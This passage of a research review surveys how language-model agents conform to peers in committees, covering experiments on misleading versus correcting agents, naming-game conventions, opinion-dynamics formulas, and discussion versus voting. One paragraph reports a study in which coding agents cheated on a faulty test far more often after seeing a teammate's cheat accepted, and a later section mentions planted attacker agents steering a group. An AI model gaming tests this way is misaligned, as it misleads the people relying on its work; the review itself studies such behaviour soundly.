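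Resistance on one test didn't guarantee resistance on another, either. Yi-1.5-34B gave in on only 1.8% of its correct MMLU answers, the lowest rate of all, but on 63.0% of its correct SimpleQA answers. Hussain and Nielbo's explanation is that a model resists when it can check the answer itself. That would also explain why Gemma-27b's consistency on sarcasm did so little to keep it from giving in.

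An agent that gives in to its peers may still keep traces of its first view. *Silent Dissent* looked for such traces inside four open models, which gave in between 8% and 90% of the time.

 

In the model that gave in most, the internal signal for the original premise was only 6% as strong as in agents whose peers agreed with them, but in the model that gave in least, it was stronger than in those agents. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports this only as an observation because the comparison used different questions for each group and the two models in between did not fit the pattern.

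### Dissenters, confidence and group labels

In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, replacing one of four wrong peers with a peer who gave the right answer lowered conformity by 7.5 percentage points on MMLU and 16 on SimpleQA. The dissenter seems to have helped more by naming the right answer than by breaking the unanimity or shrinking the majority. When the fourth peer instead gave a *different wrong* answer, which also left a majority of three, models kept their right answers on MMLU only 1.5 points more often than against a unanimous group, a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

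Other experiments on lone allies have had conflicting results. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested moral judgments and found that GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-3.7-Max all conformed less when one of three peers supported them than when all three opposed them. Soffer and colleagues, who gave their agents group labels, found that an ally from the same group as a wrong majority made almost no difference. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from another, conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4%. Their ally faced a larger majority than in the other two experiments, which may partly explain the difference.

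Stating certainty also backfired. "I am absolutely certain the answer is A" was less persuasive than a plain statement on all three of Hussain and Nielbo's tests, and for at least 21 of the 23 models on each. Adding a reason raised conformity slightly, even though the reason was only that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation". Hussain and Nielbo think models treat a reason as evidence and a claim of certainty as grounds for suspicion. This is plausible, but they tried only one wording for each, and adding a reason raised conformity in only 12 to 16 of the 23 models.

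Group labels come closest to isolating social influence from information, because only the label changes while the peers' answers stay the same. Soffer and colleagues labelled groups by colour, which carries no information about who is likely to be right. When agents were told they belonged to "Group Blue", conformity to a wrong majority was 16.4% with blue peers and 4.2% with green peers, compared with 13.3% without labels. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap, to 8.0% with blue peers and 4.8% with green peers.

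Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*. They designed some tasks to bring out conformity aimed at accuracy, and others to bring out conformity aimed at gaining acceptance or avoiding conflict. Up to five of their six models showed both kinds.

### Resistance and receptivity

A committee member that never changes its answer can't be misled, but it can't be corrected either. Hussain and Nielbo therefore measured two rates. Resistance is how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers unanimously give a wrong one. Receptivity is how often it adopts the right answer from unanimous peers after getting the question wrong alone. They then tried five changes to the prompt and, separately, step-by-step reasoning. These are the MMLU results:

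| Remedy | Change | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| Devil's Advocate | One peer gives a different wrong answer | 76.4% | 55.9% |
| Question Distillation | Focus on the question and the facts | 80.0% | 53.8% |
| Empowered Persona | Act as a confident, independent expert | 79.4% | 50.1% |
| Anchored Reconsideration | Switch only for a specific reason | 79.8% | 48.9% |
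| Reflection | Reconsider the question on its merits | 82.8% | 44.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Work through the question before answering | 77.5% | 61.8% |

All five prompt changes raised resistance and lowered receptivity. When the two rates are plotted against each other, these five prompts and the unmodified one lie close to a downward line, which accounts for 88% of the variation in resistance on MMLU, 80% on GPQA and 90% on SimpleQA. The slope was also negative within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and within all 23 on the other tests, so the pattern isn't a product of averaging. Hussain and Nielbo wrote Anchored Reconsideration specifically to avoid this trade-off, but it failed to do so.

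Their explanation is that a model that has to answer immediately can rely only on its own earlier answer and its peers' answers. An instruction can make it give more weight to one or the other, but gives it no information about which is right.

Whether reflection helps overall depends on who the peers are. It gains 7.9 points of resistance but loses 15.3 points of receptivity, so it helps only if right agents face unanimously wrong peers about twice as often as wrong agents face unanimously right ones. In a committee of five whose members are each independently right 75% of the time, a lone wrong member facing four right peers is at least 27 times as common as a lone right member facing four wrong ones (0.25 × 0.75⁴ against 0.75 × 0.25⁴). Real members share many of their errors, so the true ratio would differ, but making agents more stubborn could easily lower such a committee's accuracy.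 Making them more stubborn makes more sense if someone may have planted misleading peers.

Step-by-step reasoning can move a model off the line because a derivation gives it something to judge by besides the two answers. Across all of MMLU, the gains from reasoning were too small to distinguish from chance. On the 20 subjects where one can typically work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, resistance rose from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. On the 37 subjects that mostly test recall, neither changed much. On GPQA and SimpleQA, results with reasoning fell roughly on the same line as the prompt changes. SimpleQA has nothing to derive, and these models seldom complete the derivations that GPQA needs.

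Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing the overall pattern, which makes the result less secure. A rater who knew nothing about the study used their written criterion and agreed on 56 of the 57 subjects. This shows that Hussain and Nielbo applied the criterion consistently, but confirming the pattern would require a new set of questions. They also suggest that looking up outside evidence would work where reasoning fails, but they did not test this.

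### Is it easier to mislead a model than to correct it?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters the answers of six simulated peers. They measured how often the models replaced a right answer with a wrong one (a harmful revision) or a wrong answer with a right one (a beneficial revision). Harmful revisions rose from 15.6% when the peers' answers were mixed to 62.9% when all six peers gave wrong answers. Beneficial revisions rose less, from 32.7% with mixed answers to 51.5% when all six peers were right.

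The comparison is less lopsided than it looks, because the mixed panel already favoured the right answer. Three of its members gave that answer, and the other three each gave a different wrong one. This should make harmful revisions less common and beneficial ones more common with the mixed panel, so a wrong panel has more room to increase harmful revisions than a right panel has to increase beneficial ones. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model first got wrong are probably harder.

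Hussain and Nielbo's larger models, by contrast, were easier to correct than to mislead. On MMLU, unanimous peers got them to abandon 22.8% of their right answers and correct 59.6% of their wrong ones. The corresponding figures were 54.8% and 70.0% on GPQA, and 71.0% and 94.3% on SimpleQA. So language models are not, as a general rule, easier to mislead than to correct. The pattern doesn't hold even for all four of Qu and colleagues' models. Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its right answers and corrected 98.2% of its wrong ones, so it followed the group almost every time.

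Qu and colleagues also counted changes from one wrong answer to another. When all six peers agreed on a wrong option, 56.8% of initially wrong answers were changed to that option. In a committee, revisions like these would create agreement without improving accuracy.

In their experiment, reasoning cut harmful revisions under a unanimously wrong panel from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also made beneficial revisions rarer. One likely reason this differs from Hussain and Nielbo's result is that Qu and colleagues had models reason both before and after seeing the peers. The earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation, so a model could reread its own argument for a wrong answer. A final prompt to reflect had much the same effect as in Hussain and Nielbo's tests, lowering harmful revisions to 41.2% and beneficial ones from 52.7% to 33.4%.

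Hu argues in *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) that it is difficult to let agents revise freely and then cancel only the harmful revisions. A revision is harmful exactly when it moves away from a right answer, so a system can identify harmful revisions only if it knows which original answers were right. A system that could reliably do this would have little need for peers.

The argument is nearly true by definition, so its force depends on how well models can tell when they are right. Hu measured this with AUROC, the probability that a signal, such as stated confidence, ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect knowledge gives 1. Across six model families, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89. A filter that caught about 95% of harmful revisions also blocked most of the beneficial ones, and a classifier given the models' written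 reasons for revising did no better than chance.

Hu also adjusted the models' internal activations along a direction associated with being right. Within the practical range, this changed how often the models revised their answers, but harmful and beneficial revisions increased or decreased together. Hu found it more useful to act before the revision. A unanimously wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed one, so a system can reduce harm by not presenting agents with an artificial consensus. The peers in these experiments supplied only a vote count, sometimes with their average confidence. Peers who give arguments might provide evidence that helps a model tell good corrections from bad ones.

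### Current frontier models

Most of these figures come from small or older models. Laustsen and colleagues used compressed versions of open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, Qu and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, and Ko and colleagues got their main results from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hussain and Nielbo tested models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, including a few from 2026 that had mixed results. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave up only 3.4% of its correct answers on MMLU but 43.8% on SimpleQA, while Granite-4.1-30b gave up 21.5% on MMLU and 78.9% on SimpleQA.

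Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six recent commercial models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*. Each model first filled the blank in a sentence 100 times, to show which words it favoured. It then chose among two of the candidate words and two fillers, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked the candidate word it chose less often.

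All six models conformed, but only towards answers close to their own. With ten other participants, the share choosing the group's word rose by 49 percentage points when it was another word the model often wrote. The share rose by 30 points for a word with nearly the same meaning that the model never wrote in 100 attempts, and by about zero for a word that changed the sentence's meaning. For the model's own alternative words, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Going from five participants to ten made little difference on average.

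So even a frontier model that never gives an answer alone may adopt it in a group. But several words can fit a blank, and a model can accept a near-synonym without giving a worse answer. Yielding in this way is much weaker than giving up a correct fact. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a series of small, plausible steps could lead a model far from its own view, though their experiment tested only single steps.

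Peers can also change recent models' actions as well as their answers. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 7% of lone GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated on a programming task with a faulty test, compared with 94% of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The teammates account for only part of the increase in cheating, since 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when they were just told that code passing the visible tests is accepted.

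## Can a group end up where none of its members started?

In the experiments above, agents that gave in to their peers switched to an answer the peers already held. It would be stranger for a group to settle on an answer that no member gave at the start. This is impossible in the classical mathematical model of group opinion.

### Why averaging keeps a group within its starting range

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed that each member of a group repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the members' opinions, including its own. If xⱼ is the opinion of member j, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that member i gives it, then

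new xᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ

where no weight is negative and each member's weights sum to one.

Suppose three members give a claim probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and each puts half its weight on itself and a quarter on each of the others. After one round their probabilities are 0.675, 0.7 and 0.725, and with more rounds they approach 0.7. Different weights could produce different results, but always between 0.6 and 0.8, because an average can't fall outside the range of the numbers in it. All three started out thinking the claim was probably true, so averaging can't make them reject it. If all three had started at 0.7, they would have stayed there.

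By contrast, averaging can reverse the majority answer in a divided group. If the members start at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.9, the majority says no. With the same weights, they move to 0.5625, 0.5625 and 0.675 after one round, so all three now say yes. Each member would have kept its answer if it had been alone, so this is a group-only revision. But because one member said yes from the start, averaging explains only how a confident minority can win over the majority, not how a unanimous group changes its answer.

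Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, point out that two well-known refinements of the averaging model also keep a group within the range of its members' starting opinions. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, members also give weight to their own first opinions, and in bounded-confidence models, they average only the opinions close to theirs. Every new opinion is still an average of old ones. If a real group leaves its starting range, its members must be responding to something besides one another's opinions, or responding to those opinions in some way other than averaging.

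### Conventions that go against their members' preferences

The clearest cases of a group settling on something its members disfavoured come from the naming game, a word-matching game that Flint and colleagues simulated. Agents are paired at random, and both gain 100 points if their words match or lose 50 if they don't. They then see each other's words. Each agent remembers the words and points from its last five encounters. The prompt gives each agent the goal of maximising its own points and doesn't mention a wider population, so nothing directly rewards agreement across the group.

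Flint and colleagues didn't have the models write out every move. Each encounter has four possible combinations of words, so a memory of up to five encounters can be in 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 states. For each state, they gave the model the matching prompt and read its logits, the raw scores from which it computes the probability of each possible next fragment of text. If the two words have scores s₁ and s₂, the probability of picking the first is

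P = e^(s₁/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + e^(s₂/T))

where T, the temperature, controls how random the choice is and was 0.5 here. Simulated agents then drew their words from the stored probabilities. This gave nearly the same results as generating the text, and it was cheap enough for populations of up to a million, according to Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London.

An agent's individual preference is the probability with which it picks each word when its memory is empty. Flint and colleagues compared this with the outcomes of 1,000 runs for each of eleven word pairs and four models, in populations of 24. Interaction sometimes amplified a preference, as when agents that leaned towards *Mexican* over *American* settled on *Mexican* more reliably than their leaning alone would suggest. It also created a preference in populations that favoured *African* over *White*, although their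 agents had individually preferred neither. In other cases it reversed a preference, as when Llama 3.1 70B agents preferred *straight* to *gay* when tested alone but settled on *gay* in populations of six or more.

Standard versions of the naming game, in which each agent has a fixed bias, can produce only the amplification. The other two effects require agents whose preferences depend on what they remember.

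Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o populations choosing between *White* and *African* settled on *African* in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and all runs with 1,000. A few chance matches early on can fill most of a small group's memories with one word, but chance averages out in a large group, so even a slight systematic bias decides the outcome. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The reversal appeared only in groups of six or more, so a test with three or five agents would have missed it.

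For very large populations, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with a mean-field equation, which tracks the share of agents in each memory state and ignores chance. Let xₖ be the share in state k, and let Pₖ(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. Then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

The first term counts agents leaving state k, and the double sum counts agents entering it. The population usually settles with every memory full of the same word. For some word pairs, only one of the two possible agreements is stable, meaning the population returns to it after a small disturbance. For others, both are stable, and a population that starts with empty memories ends up agreeing on the favoured word. With Llama and the pair *less* and *more*, neither agreement is stable, so large populations never settle.

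The equation shows how a slight pull wins, but not where the pull comes from. The first paper to run this game with language models, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), offers an answer. When Llama 3.1 70B agents chose between the letters Q and M, their first choice was M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Their second choice was also balanced, but by the third encounter they chose M 56.3% of the time.

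The difference came mostly from how agents responded to failure. When an agent played M against a partner's Q, then switched to Q and met a partner playing M, it went back to M 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. As M became more common, agents succeeded with it more often, which made it more common still.

The agents therefore had a preference all along, but it showed only after certain mixed histories, so a test with an empty memory couldn't reveal it. The group supplies those histories. Flint and colleagues' simulations use only the responses of single agents to 1,365 possible memories, so anyone who had measured all those responses could in principle have predicted the reversal without running a group.

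Ashery and colleagues also found that a unanimous group can change its convention without outside pressure. They started populations with every agent's memory full of successful encounters with the weaker letter. Llama 3.1 70B populations switched to the stronger letter because agents sometimes tried it and were then more likely to stay with it. In other models, a convention broke only when the researchers planted agents that always played the other letter. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the starting letter.

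### Is a convention a conclusion?

The naming game doesn't show that groups abandon beliefs their members hold, because words such as *straight* and *gay* aren't right or wrong answers in the game. An agent that switches words is like a newcomer to Britain who starts driving on the left without changing their mind about which side is better. By switching after its partners have used the other word, the agent makes a better guess about its next partner and will score more points. The model's task in the prompt is to predict a player's next choice.

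Flint and colleagues describe the bias they report as "internal to the coordination process" and distinguish it from a departure from human values. Flint also told Quadir that there was no reason to think collusion, deception or cooperation were unaffected by group size. The suspicion is reasonable, but the experiments didn't test it.

The result is more relevant to committees under pressure to agree. Under a consensus rule, members have to predict what the others will accept as part of the task. Members have less reason to match one another in a plain majority vote on a factual question, and they also have evidence to check their answers against. The naming game contains no evidence, so it can't show how strong the pull towards agreement would be when evidence points the other way.

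### Drifting towards an unstated view

Groups that discuss factual claims also move outside the range of opinions they started with. Dhayalkar measured how small models change a stated probability after hearing from a peer, and also ran groups of 12 agents for eight rounds. If the agents only averaged their opinions, the gap between the highest and lowest could never grow, but it grew in 6–26% of rounds, depending on the model.

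The groups' final averages depended mainly on the model. On false claims, Gemma-3-4B groups finished with an average probability of 0.79 and Qwen2.5-7B groups with 0.73, while Llama-3.1-8B groups finished at 0.14. Changing the model moved the result by up to 0.82, compared with at most 0.11 for changing who could talk to whom. In larger simulations based on the measured responses, populations of the two smallest Qwen models ended at the same average whether they started at 0.3 or 0.7.

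Small shifts can add up to take a group where none of its members started. If each exchange raises the group's average by 0.02, 20 exchanges raise it from 0.4 to 0.8. Dhayalkar therefore suggests testing a model in pairs on known false claims before using it in a group. This test may not be enough, because when Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B were tested in pairs, their belief in false claims fell slightly on average, yet their groups ended up believing them. One possible reason is that the pairs discussed fifteen false claims and the real groups only two.

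Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with agents that exchanged written messages. The agents usually reached agreement, but what they agreed on depended on the subject and the model's biases, and hardly at all on their starting opinions. The shape of the network affected how quickly they agreed, much as the averaging model predicts. So the classical theory may help predict how quickly agents will agree, even when it is wrong about what they will agree on.

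In Dhayalkar's experiments, however, the researcher assigned the starting opinions by writing them into the conversation as if each agent had already stated a percentage. An agent assigned 30% on a claim that the model would otherwise rate as likely might return to a higher figure without hearing from other agents. A group that ends outside the range of its assigned opinions is therefore weaker evidence of a group effect than one that ends outside the range of opinions its agents formed themselves.

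Pokharel and Dantu did let their agents form their own opinions. Three copies of a model diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms and gave probabilities for their top five candidates. In each of five further rounds, every agent saw its own previous answer and one neighbour's, with short explanations. In one run with Llama-3.1-70B, the agents started with nearly identical beliefs, and the probability they gave to the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93.

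Their explanation is that each agent has a hidden "anchor", an internal belief that it doesn't state at first but keeps moving towards. For an agent with opinion xᵢ, a neighbour with opinion xⱼ and an anchor bᵢ, the rule is

new xᵢ = xᵢ − α(xᵢ − xⱼ) − βᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ)

where α is the strength of the neighbour's pull and βᵢ is the strength of the anchor's. Suppose all three agents start at 0.60 with an anchor of 0.95. With βᵢ = 0.34, the average that Pokharel and Dantu estimated for Llama, they move to 0.72 after one round and 0.91 after five. That is close to what happened in the COVID run.

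The agents in this example agree at every step, so xᵢ − xⱼ is always zero and the neighbours have no effect. Under the model, each agent would have changed in exactly the same way alone. The anchor explains how a unanimous group can leave its starting range, but the change it produces doesn't require a group. Testing this would take a solo control, which the experiment didn't include. In the COVID run, moreover, the agents became more confident in the diagnosis they already favoured, so their conclusion didn't change.

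Another possible explanation is that an agent may treat a neighbour's agreement as independent evidence. If three doctors each reach 60% from independent evidence, learning that the others agree should make each of them more confident than 60%. Agents would usually be wrong to reason this way here, because copies of one model that read the same symptoms provide little independent evidence.

The evidence for anchors is also weak for models other than Llama. Pokharel and Dantu fitted their rule to some runs and used it to predict others. For Llama, it explained 44% of the variation in how opinions changed, compared with about 5% for the averaging models. For Qwen3-32B it did no better than averaging, and for gpt-oss-20b it did much worse. Llama groups moved outside their starting range by more than 0.10 in 77% of runs, while groups of the other two models did so in about a quarter. Pokharel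 and Dantu acknowledge that they inferred the anchors from the stated probabilities rather than finding them inside the model. The movement wasn't reliably towards the truth, since Llama groups were right in 43% of runs and the others in 57%.

### Do like-minded agents keep their shared opinion?

A group of agents that all argue for the same side of a political question seems to offer a simple test, because no member should be persuaded by an opposing view that nobody presents. Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2026), in *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, gave two agents the same strong liberal or conservative stance on one of eight American political topics and had them exchange 20 messages. They ran each combination 50 times with nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Another model classified the stance of each message.

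The agents often argued for the other side at some point, and much more often when they had started as conservatives. When conservative Mixtral agents discussed climate change, they drifted to the liberal side in 92% of conversations even between just two agents, and in 96% with five and 86% with ten. Liberal agents in the same test never drifted to the conservative side. When Coppolillo and colleagues instead asked each agent a single multiple-choice question about its stance, most models gave the answer that matched their instructions.

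This contrast is probably exaggerated, for two reasons. The questionnaire score was an average of ten answers, but the conversation score used the *largest* departure from the assigned stance in each conversation. The largest of 20 values will usually be well above the average even if there is no trend. Also, when the classifier detected a new opinion, the program rewrote the agent's instructions to match it, so a single odd or misclassified message could cause a lasting change. The classifier was fairly accurate, but a second one found conservative drift in 30% of the liberal conversations about climate change, where the first had found none.

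Coppolillo and colleagues argue that the first change of stance can't be due to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever it reads, because at that point the agent has read only messages from its own side. That seems right, and it also counts against a group effect. The most likely cause is that the model drops its assigned role and returns to its usual views, and an agent writing 20 messages alone might do the same. Coppolillo and colleagues compared the conversations only with single questions, so their experiment doesn't show whether it would. Peer influence may matter more after the first change, when the other agent has a new position to follow.

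Other studies have found that like-minded groups became more extreme. In *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024), the degree of polarisation depended on the number of agents, their assigned personas and whether they gave reasons. Agents may also form such groups themselves. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, the share of interactions within the same political camp rose by 157% to 383% over time. Groups drifted in both directions in *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), where majorities on political statements moved from left to right more often than from right to left.

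### Following the majority

An agent can also depart from averaging by giving the majority more than its share of influence. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two arbitrary labels. They then repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it everyone else's label, and asked it to choose again. Let m be the difference between the shares of agents with the first and second label, so that a 60–40 split gives m = 0.2. For all but one of the models, the probability of choosing the first label was close to

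P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the "majority force".

In a group split 60–40, an agent that copied a random peer would choose the majority's label 60% of the time. An agent with β = 2 chooses it 69% of the time, so the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.5, the figure is only 55%, so the majority tends to shrink. The change from shrinking to growing occurs at β = 1. Groups of 50 agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while groups running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

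For most models, β fell as the group grew, so agreement became very unlikely above a certain size. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. De Marzo and colleagues compare this with the limit on the size of informal human groups. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to models having trouble telling which side is ahead in a long list of nearly balanced votes. The models could still recognise a 75–25 majority at any group size. De Marzo and colleagues had found no major differences between models or list lengths on simple counting tasks. This is some evidence against the second paper's explanation, though recognising a narrow majority may be harder than the counting they tested.

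Arbitrary labels raise the same problem as the naming game. In an interview for *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo described the set-up as "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". A later paper moved closer to real opinions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing positions and added the model's own bias, h, to the formula:

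P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

With Gemma 3 27B, groups of 50 that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved to self-identification. When 45 of the 50 started with biological sex classification, nearly all groups stayed there. When 35 did, some groups ended at self-identification and others at biological sex classification. Groups choosing between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" moved to renewable energy from any starting point.

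The formula explains the difference. A large group stops changing when m = tanh(β(m + h)). With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent that sees an even split picks the favoured position 60% of the time. But the equation also has a solution at m ≈ −0.93, where about 96% of the group hold the other position and can stay there indefinitely because each agent sees nearly everyone else holding it. This solution disappears when h exceeds about 0.27, a preference strong enough that an agent seeing an even split picks the favoured position about 74% of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the region where a group can get stuck this way.

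A group in this trap holds a position that its members would mostly reject if they saw an even split. The researchers assigned the starting positions, however, so the group didn't get there by itself. A committee whose members first answer privately will usually start on the side they favour, and majority-following then keeps it there. Something else, such as planted agents, has to move it to the other side. De Marzo and colleagues showed that a group can stay on the disfavoured side after the planted agents are removed. In the example they plot, 35 planted agents joined a group of 50, although they write of "small numbers" of attackers.

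El and colleagues let agents form their own first opinions and exchange reasons as well as votes. They ran about 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents over eight rounds, on mathematics problems with two possible answers and on political statements. Each agent had its own persona, and the prompt labelled some of its contacts as friendly and others as unfriendly. Their basic formula resembles De Marzo's, but gives each agent its own leaning:

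P(agent i says yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h)), where h = β × (sum of its contacts' votes) + gᵢ

A yes counts as +1 and a no as −1, with the sign flipped for unfriendly contacts. The agent's own leaning is gᵢ. An agent with gᵢ = −0.5 and no contacts says yes 38% of the time. If it has five friendly contacts, four of whom say yes, and β is 0.5, this rises to 73%.

El and colleagues got much better predictions by estimating separate strengths of influence for friendly and unfriendly contacts. This version predicted an agent's next answer with a balanced accuracy of 75–86%, compared with 50% for always predicting no change. It did about as well on groups of 64 in which half the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Friendly contacts pulled agents toward their answers much more strongly than unfriendly ones pushed them away, which helps explain why agreement became more common over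 time. On mathematics problems, agents with the right answer had a stronger pull than those with the wrong one.

With some models, the initial majority weakened or reversed in 11–12% of groups. The agents in these groups started with their own opinions, so the reversals are better evidence about committees than the traps with assigned positions. But El and colleagues counted any split of roughly 60–40 or wider as a clear majority. A reversal may therefore mean only that a large minority persuaded the rest, which could also happen in DeGroot's model if the minority's opinions carried more weight.

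## Does discussion do more than voting and self-correction?

Several agents can be more accurate than one without discussing their answers. They can vote, either directly or after each agent checks its own work. In comparisons made mostly with small models, discussion is usually no more accurate than these methods, which take less compute, and is sometimes less accurate. It does better when something makes right answers more persuasive than wrong ones.

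### Why discussion may change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They model an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. (Formally, the counts define a Dirichlet distribution. The agent draws a set of answer probabilities from it, then uses those probabilities to draw its answer.) After each round, the agent adds 1 to the matching count for every answer it reads, including its own.

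Let the agent's count for the right answer be α and its total count S, so its belief in the right answer is p = α/S. If it reads n answers and c of them are right, then

new p = (α + c) / (S + n)

Only c is uncertain. Each agent gives the right answer with a probability equal to its belief, so the expected value of c is the sum of the beliefs of the n agents. Now assume that those beliefs average p, the reader's own belief. The expected value of c is then np, and since α = pS,

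expected new p = (pS + np) / (S + n) = p

Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. A gambler's wealth in a fair game is the standard example. Discussion can move an agent's belief a long way in either direction, but on average it brings the agent no closer to the right answer.

The derivation requires a symmetry condition that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds when all agents start with the same counts and every agent reads everyone's answers, because they then update identically. It also holds for an agent that reads only its own answers, so self-correction is as neutral as discussion in this model.

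The condition fails when the agents differ. Suppose one agent has counts of (4, 1) for the right and wrong answers, another has (1, 4), and each reads both agents' answers. The first agent's expected belief in the right answer falls from 0.8 to 0.71, while the second's rises from 0.2 to 0.29. These changes cancel, so the average stays at 0.5.

Neutrality follows from the assumption that agents count answers without judging them, so a right answer has exactly as much influence as a wrong one. Real agents also read one another's reasoning, and El and colleagues found that agents with the right answer to a mathematics problem had more influence. The theorem therefore describes what happens if agents only count answers, but it can't establish whether they do.

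### How five agents can change their minds by luck

Suppose five agents each start with counts of (3, 2), so each gives the right answer with probability 0.6. After one round of reading all five answers, each agent's belief in the right answer is (3 + c)/10:

| Right answers among the five | Probability | Each agent's new belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 |
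| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 |

The average new belief is still 0.6. But 8.7% of the time, at most one of the five answers is right, and all five agents' beliefs drop below one half. An agent that saw only its own answer would move to 4/6 = 0.67 or 3/6 = 0.50, so its belief could not drop below one half in that round. If the committee reports whichever answer its members' average belief favours, the drop produces a group-only revision, even though no member has received new evidence.

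An isolated agent can also reach the same point if it has more rounds. Two wrong answers in a row, which happen 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5), would take it to 3/7 = 0.43. The difference between the committee and its solo control may therefore shrink with more rounds.

But if the committee in the example votes, its first vote is already wrong when at most one of the first five answers is right. Discussion then leads every member to believe the result of that unlucky vote, and doesn't reverse the committee's conclusion.

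Discussion also makes the next vote slightly less accurate in this example. A majority of five independent agents, each right with probability 0.6, is right 68.3% of the time, but only 66.7% of the time after one round of discussion. Each agent is as likely to be right as before, but the agents are now more likely to be wrong together, so voting corrects fewer of their mistakes.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, calculate a group's effective number of voters as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of members and ρ is the correlation between their answers. By this formula, five members with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones.

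### Discussion against a simple vote

Choi and colleagues compared committees of five with single agents on seven tests, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of everyday reasoning, and judging which of two chatbot responses is better. These are the average scores:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
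| Two rounds, everyone reads everyone | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds, everyone reads everyone | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds, each agent reads only some peers | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Two rounds, a central agent merges the answers | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting without discussion had the highest average score for both models, and longer discussions scored lower than shorter ones. For Qwen, though, voting beat two rounds of open discussion only because of arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and discussion 76%. On the other six tests, discussion averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. For Llama, voting still led by 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded.

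Discussion and voting also scored about the same with stronger models. After one round of discussion, committees of three GPT-4 agents scored within a percentage point of a vote on all four tests that Choi and colleagues gave them. Voting alone got 99.7% of the arithmetic right, so discussion could hardly improve on it. Current frontier models would presumably score too high on most of these tests for discussion to help much, so a useful comparison would need harder questions.

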